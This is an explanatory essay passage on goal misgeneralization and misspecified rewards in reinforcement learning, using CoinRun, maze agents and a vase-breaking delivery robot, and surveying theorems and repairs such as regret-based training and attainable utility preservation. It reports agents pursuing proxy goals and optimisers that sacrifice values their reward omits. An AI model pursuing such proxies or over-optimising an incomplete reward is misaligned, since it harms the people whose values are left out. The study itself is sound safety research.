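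Each agent had an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates value. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but they did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. When the experimenters made the end wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, although the critic gave the highest value to standing just in front of it. The actor had apparently learned something like "go right", and the critic something like "be next to the wall".

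In the training levels, an agent reached the coin exactly when it reached the wall, so it lost nothing by recognising success from either one. Bisimulation and related theories of lossless compression define which encountered situations an agent may treat alike, but they don't predict which visible feature a network will use to recognise a group. That feature determines what the agent does once the coin and the wall are in different places.

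### How many training levels must separate them

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated this result with a different training algorithm and ten training runs. Making the coin invisible hardly changed the agents' scores on levels with moved coins, so they probably collected it by accident. Agents that trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. About two thirds of those training levels had the coin short of the end, because the program placed coins at intervals of a tenth of the level.

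*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent succeeded after it continued learning in levels where the coins had been moved, even though it received no reward there. So an agent may not need rewards in the new levels to learn the right goal, though this one did need to see those levels.

The 2% figure does not carry over to other tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three mazes for a simulated mouse and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a substitute goal required different behaviour. The table shows roughly how large that share had to be before ordinary training produced the intended goal.

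| What earns the reward | The substitute | Share of separating levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the cheese | Reaching the top left corner | 10% |
| Reaching the cheese | Reaching a dish | 1% |
| Opening chests | Collecting keys | 10% |

They also prove that training can fail to rule out an agent that ignores the true goal only in a small share of levels. If scores run from 0 to 1 and that share is α, the agent loses at most α on average. Training that stops within ε of the best possible average therefore cannot rule it out if α is no bigger than ε. In the vase example with c = 0.5, a robot that always rushes loses about 0.41 in a room with a whole vase. If only 1% of its training rooms contain one, the average loss is about 0.004, which ordinary training could easily miss.

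### Which feature the agent picks up

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer a substitute that is easier to learn than the true goal. What is easy to learn seems to depend on details of the network and the images. The researchers trained one agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, matching the original line's colour rather than its shape.

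In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape generally influenced agents' choices more than colour did. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some with one goal and others with two goals in succession, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. The agents were most drawn to crosses and least drawn to the colour black. Their choices were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and for 90% of the pairs left out of the calculation, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

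The agents with two goals are more relevant to the vase example. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that were no longer part of the goal. When the two goals shared a feature, such as a colour, the agents came to value that feature more and learned much less about the new feature. An agent gains little by learning a new distinction if it can already succeed using an old one.

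The training algorithm also affects which distinctions a network keeps. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compares two networks of nearly identical design trained on the same maze. One was trained with DQN, which learns action values, and the other with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly and was also used to train the CoinRun agents. Both networks solved the maze. The DQN network gave similar codes to positions that play the same role once the directions are relabelled, such as mirror images, while the PPO network gave similar codes to positions with the same best move. A third algorithm, which learns values but gathers experience the way PPO does, behaved like DQN, so the difference probably comes from what the algorithms optimise.

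PPO's codes resemble the π* grouping, which merges whole and broken vases when the penalty c is 0.05. At that penalty, a robot trained with PPO may therefore be more likely than one trained with DQN to represent the two similarly, though a probe might still separate them.

### A penalty that arrives late

Suppose a robot trains with no penalty (c = 0), and its code doesn't distinguish whole vases from broken ones. Its owner then introduces a penalty of 0.5. The robot starts in a room with a whole vase half of the time.

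| Policy | Value with a whole vase | Value with a broken vase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rush (the old policy) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Always be careful | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| Be careful only around whole vases | 0.909 | 1 | 0.955 |

Like the forgetful robot that was careful around every vase, this robot can make up seven ninths of the shortfall by slowing down everywhere. The only sign that it hadn't learned about vases would be that it slows down needlessly in rooms where the vase is already broken.

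If only one start in ten has a whole vase, the old policy earns 0.95 on average, so a robot that can't tell the rooms apart does better to keep rushing. The best policy for a robot that can tell them apart earns 0.991. The robot that spares every vase therefore earns only about 0.041 more than the one that spares none, slightly less than the 0.045 difference when half of the vases are whole.

Further training could restore the distinction, because rushing now earns 0.5 in some rooms and 1 in others that have the same code. But once the robot is always careful, it no longer encounters that difference in reward. The persistence that Brown and Young found is another reason to doubt that the distinction would return, but a weak one, because their agents learned new goals, not penalties.

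### Three robots that break the same vase

Suppose the vase is worth 0.5 to its owner, whatever penalty the reward function gives for breaking it. Every robot in the table rushes past the vase and leaves the owner 0.41 worse off than a careful robot would.

| What went wrong | How the robot trained | Can a probe find the vase's condition? | Value estimates (whole, broken) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot doesn't represent the vase | On reward alone, with c = 0 | No | 1, 1 |
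| It represents the vase but doesn't value it | With c = 0, and also to predict camera images | Yes | 1, 1 |
| It values the vase at the wrong rate | With c = 0.05 | Yes | 0.95, 1 |

These robots look the same as they cross the room, but they need different repairs. The robot trained at c = 0.05 needs a larger penalty. The one that predicts camera images already represents the vase, so it needs a reward that refers to that representation. The one trained on reward alone also has to learn to detect the vase.

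The CoinRun critic attached no value to the coin, but this doesn't show whether the network represented it. Langosco and colleagues mapped which parts of the image most influenced the critic's output, and these always included the end wall and occasionally the coin. It is therefore unlikely that the network failed to detect the coin entirely.

### When the reward omits an attribute

A perfect representation of the world would not remove the danger of a reward that leaves out something people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by attributes that people value, such as speed and unbroken vases. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so more of one can mean less of another. A robot's reward includes only some of these attributes.

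If the robot reaches a final state, every attribute that the reward omits will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise one that the reward includes. That would increase its reward, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is that, under certain conditions, a robot that keeps optimising a reward that omits something people value will eventually push their wellbeing below any given level u, however low. The theorem assumes that the feasible states with wellbeing of at least u form a bounded set, which means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. One state in this set gives the robot the highest reward. If an omitted attribute can still fall from there, the robot can trade a little of it for more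 reward. The new state must then lie outside the set, where wellbeing is below u.

Their example is a service that recommends articles or videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's wellbeing, and total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The service starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. If it maximises only revenue plus engagement, and reduces the other two equally, it passes through a state where all four are at 5 and the total is 20, the highest possible. It then continues until revenue and engagement are each at 7.07 and the other two are at 0, so the incomplete reward, which benefited people at first, leaves them with a total of 14.1, less than they started with.

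The loss in this example is limited, because pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. Unlimited harm requires an attribute that can keep falling and keep freeing resources for others. The theorem also assumes that every attribute competes with the others, which is not always true. If a detour always gets the robot to room B without touching the vase, the robot gains nothing by breaking the vase, so the vase can survive even if the reward omits it.

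The proof holds even if the robot knows about the omitted attribute, so a robot with a perfect model does the same damage. Value-equivalent models, by contrast, can be wrong about features that never affect value. A good model may even increase the damage, since a robot that understands vases can better work out which ones to break to save time.

### When the reward has the wrong exchange rates

A reward can include everything people care about and still lead to a bad outcome. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) cite an objection from a reviewer named Neth that the earlier theorem covers only rewards that leave out an attribute. They therefore study rewards that increase with every attribute but trade attributes off at different rates than people do.

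Their result depends on the frontier, the set of states in which nobody can improve one attribute without worsening another. If the possible states are bounded, a reward of this kind can lead to an outcome worth at most η to people exactly when some state on the frontier is worth η or less. A robot that maximises such a reward ends up on the frontier, because anywhere else it could raise one attribute without lowering the others. Conversely, every state on the frontier maximises some reward of this kind. No possible state is better in one attribute and at least as good in the rest, so a surface of equal reward can curve around the region of such improvements and touch the possible states only at the chosen state, where the reward is then highest.

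One of their examples is an automated restaurant that balances customer satisfaction against the number of meals served. Suppose the squares of the two add up to at most 1, and people value satisfaction twice as much as meals. The best state is then worth 2.24 to them. A reward with the weights reversed leads to a state worth 1.79, or 80% of the best. Some rewards that increase with both attributes lead to the worst state on the frontier, the set of states where neither attribute can increase without reducing the other. In that state, the restaurant serves as many meals as possible but satisfies nobody, which is worth 1, or 45% of the best. No such reward leads to a restaurant that serves no meals and satisfies nobody, because that state is not on the frontier.

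The harm a wrong rate can do therefore depends heavily on which options exist. In the vase example, any penalty above 1/11 makes the robot careful around whole vases. So a penalty of 0.1 protects a vase worth 0.5 as well as the correct penalty would, but a penalty of 0.09 doesn't protect it at all.

Cross and colleagues also consider rewards that agree with people's values almost everywhere. If the world varies continuously, then however small the permitted disagreement, some reward within that limit is highest at the state people consider worst. They prove this by adding a narrow spike at that state to an otherwise nearly accurate reward. The robot must be able to single out the state to aim for it, so the problem is again not a missing representation.

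This proves that terrible rewards exist, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues say the spiked reward is not very natural, and they expect the most natural of the rewards that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Their result also concerns the limit in which the robot optimises as hard as possible. They suggest designs that optimise less hard, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the better actions instead of always taking the best.

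### Features that survive without being needed

Trained networks often keep more than their task requires, which is the main reply to the worry that they will not represent what people value. AlphaZero's network has the capacity to represent far more about the board than it uses. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) investigates how a transformer learns a feature that does not help it predict the immediate next token. The feature may help with a later prediction, since the transformer can use features from earlier positions. Or it may be useful at other positions in the sequence and also appear where it doesn't help, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position.

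They tested this on a simple task in which a network reads random symbols and then has to repeat the most common one. While the symbols are still arriving, a record of which symbol has been most common so far doesn't help predict the next one, but the network keeps one anyway. When they blocked both indirect routes during training, probes recovered this record much less accurately.

They also retrained a network on lists of Othello moves and measured how much each source of training signal contributed to its representation of the board. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in the study's own units, where a higher number means a larger contribution.

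| Source of the signal | Squares that affect which moves are legal next | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next move | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Predicting later moves | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Weights shared between positions | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All together | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The network learns about currently irrelevant squares mainly because it uses the same weights when they are relevant. But it represents them less well than relevant ones, which may help explain why Othello networks confuse boards with the same legal moves.

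These features survive because they are useful somewhere in training. The vase's condition is never useful to a robot trained only on reward at c = 0, so neither route would teach the robot to represent it. A network first trained on a broad collection of text and images probably represents whether a vase is whole before it starts training to deliver parcels, because the distinction helps it predict what people write about the vase and what a picture of it looks like. The network would then lose the distinction only if later training erased it.

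The evidence that broadly trained models keep such distinctions available is indirect. Halvagal and colleagues described their maze to Qwen2.5-72B, a language model, in different formats. In every format, the model gave similar codes to positions with the same best move. It gave similar codes to positions with the same role in the maze only when a text drawing made the structure visible, not when a list of connections gave the same information. So what a broadly trained model emphasises can depend on how the task is presented. The researchers did not train the model further on a reward that ignored a feature, so they did not test whether the feature would last.

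Some training objectives give an agent a reason to notice the vase even without a penalty. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) studies agents that learn to reach as wide a variety of outcomes as possible. It proves that their minimal representations ignore anything that the agent can't influence and that doesn't affect what it can influence. That includes a film playing behind the robot but not a vase the robot can break, a difference that reward-based theories miss. The proof does not guarantee that such agents keep everything they can influence. They could also drop distinctions that matter a great deal to people, such as whether the vase is an heirloom or a cheap copy, because these make no difference to what the robot can do.

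### Repairs

If the reward is right but two features coincide in training, training on more varied levels helps. Designers may not know which features coincide, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a program to search for the levels with the highest regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. At c = 0.5, a robot that always rushes has a regret of 0.41 in rooms with a whole vase and zero in the others, so the program would train it in rooms with whole vases even if they were rare.

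In the maze where the cheese usually lay in the corner, every version of this method worked when 1% of levels separated the cheese from the corner, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The strongest version, which also edits levels and uses the best possible score in each, was robust in all three mazes, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. When it had to estimate the best score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training on the task with keys and chests. High scores are hard to reach by chance in that task, so the program incorrectly estimated where the agent was falling short.

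This repair relies on the reward being correct in the levels it finds. When c = 0, a robot incurs no regret for breaking a vase, so the program has no basis for showing it another vase.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that holds constant every attribute its reward leaves out. Any gain in its reward is then also a gain for people, but the rule can prevent improvement altogether. If the recommendation service has to keep diversity and wellbeing at 7, revenue and engagement can't rise together from 1, and the total stays at 16. The robot also needs a way to detect changes in attributes that nobody has mentioned to it.

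Attainable utility preservation, a method proposed by Alexander Turner and colleagues, tries to limit side effects without a list of what matters. The robot learns action values Q₁ to Q_N for a set of auxiliary goals, and loses reward when an action changes how well it could achieve them, compared with doing nothing (∅):

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

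Suppose c = 0 and the only auxiliary goal is to arrange flowers in the vase, which is worth 0.9 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken. With λ = 0.5, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.45, well above the 1/11 needed to make the robot careful. If we add nine goals that concern only where the robot is, and breaking the vase doesn't affect them, the average penalty falls to 0.045 and the robot rushes again. The method works best when enough of the auxiliary goals depend on things people care about. As with training on many goals, their variety matters more than their number. If the robot's code merges whole and broken vases, all its auxiliary values will be the same for both, and the penalty will be zero.

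Another possibility is to ask people what matters, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model by letting a person update the reward at regular intervals. Updates don't help if the robot may destroy resources for a tiny gain, because the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. If the robot wastes nothing, a reward based on the attributes that currently matter most to people is sure to improve things for a while, but the person has to revise it before the robot has changed the world too much.

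Combining these updates with the rule about unmentioned attributes works even better. Each time, the person names the attribute where a little more would help most and the one where a little less would hurt least, and the robot changes only those two. The recommendation service would first trade diversity for revenue until both were at 5, then wellbeing for engagement until both were at 5, reaching the best possible total of 20 in two steps. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the procedure approaches the best outcome in general, provided that gains diminish and costs rise smoothly. They did not test whether people can identify these attributes reliably.

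Language could reduce the effort the questions take. An owner's instruction to "take this to room B and don't damage anything" covers vases, mirrors and much else, and a language model could use it to choose which features the robot's state abstraction should keep. The model would probably include the vase's condition, but it could still miss things the owner didn't think to mention, such as a draught from an open door that bothers somebody in the next room.

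We can also calculate what a question is worth. Suppose the robot faces a whole vase and thinks its owner is equally likely to value it at 0 or at 0.5. If the robot doesn't ask, its best choice is to be careful, which is worth 0.909. If it asks, it can rush when the owner doesn't mind, and the average rises to 0.955. The answer is worth only 0.045 in one room, which may not justify interrupting someone. Over a hundred deliveries it is worth 4.5, if the owner's answer stays the same. A robot that merges whole and broken vases can still ask the question, but the answer won't help it tell which rooms it should be careful in.
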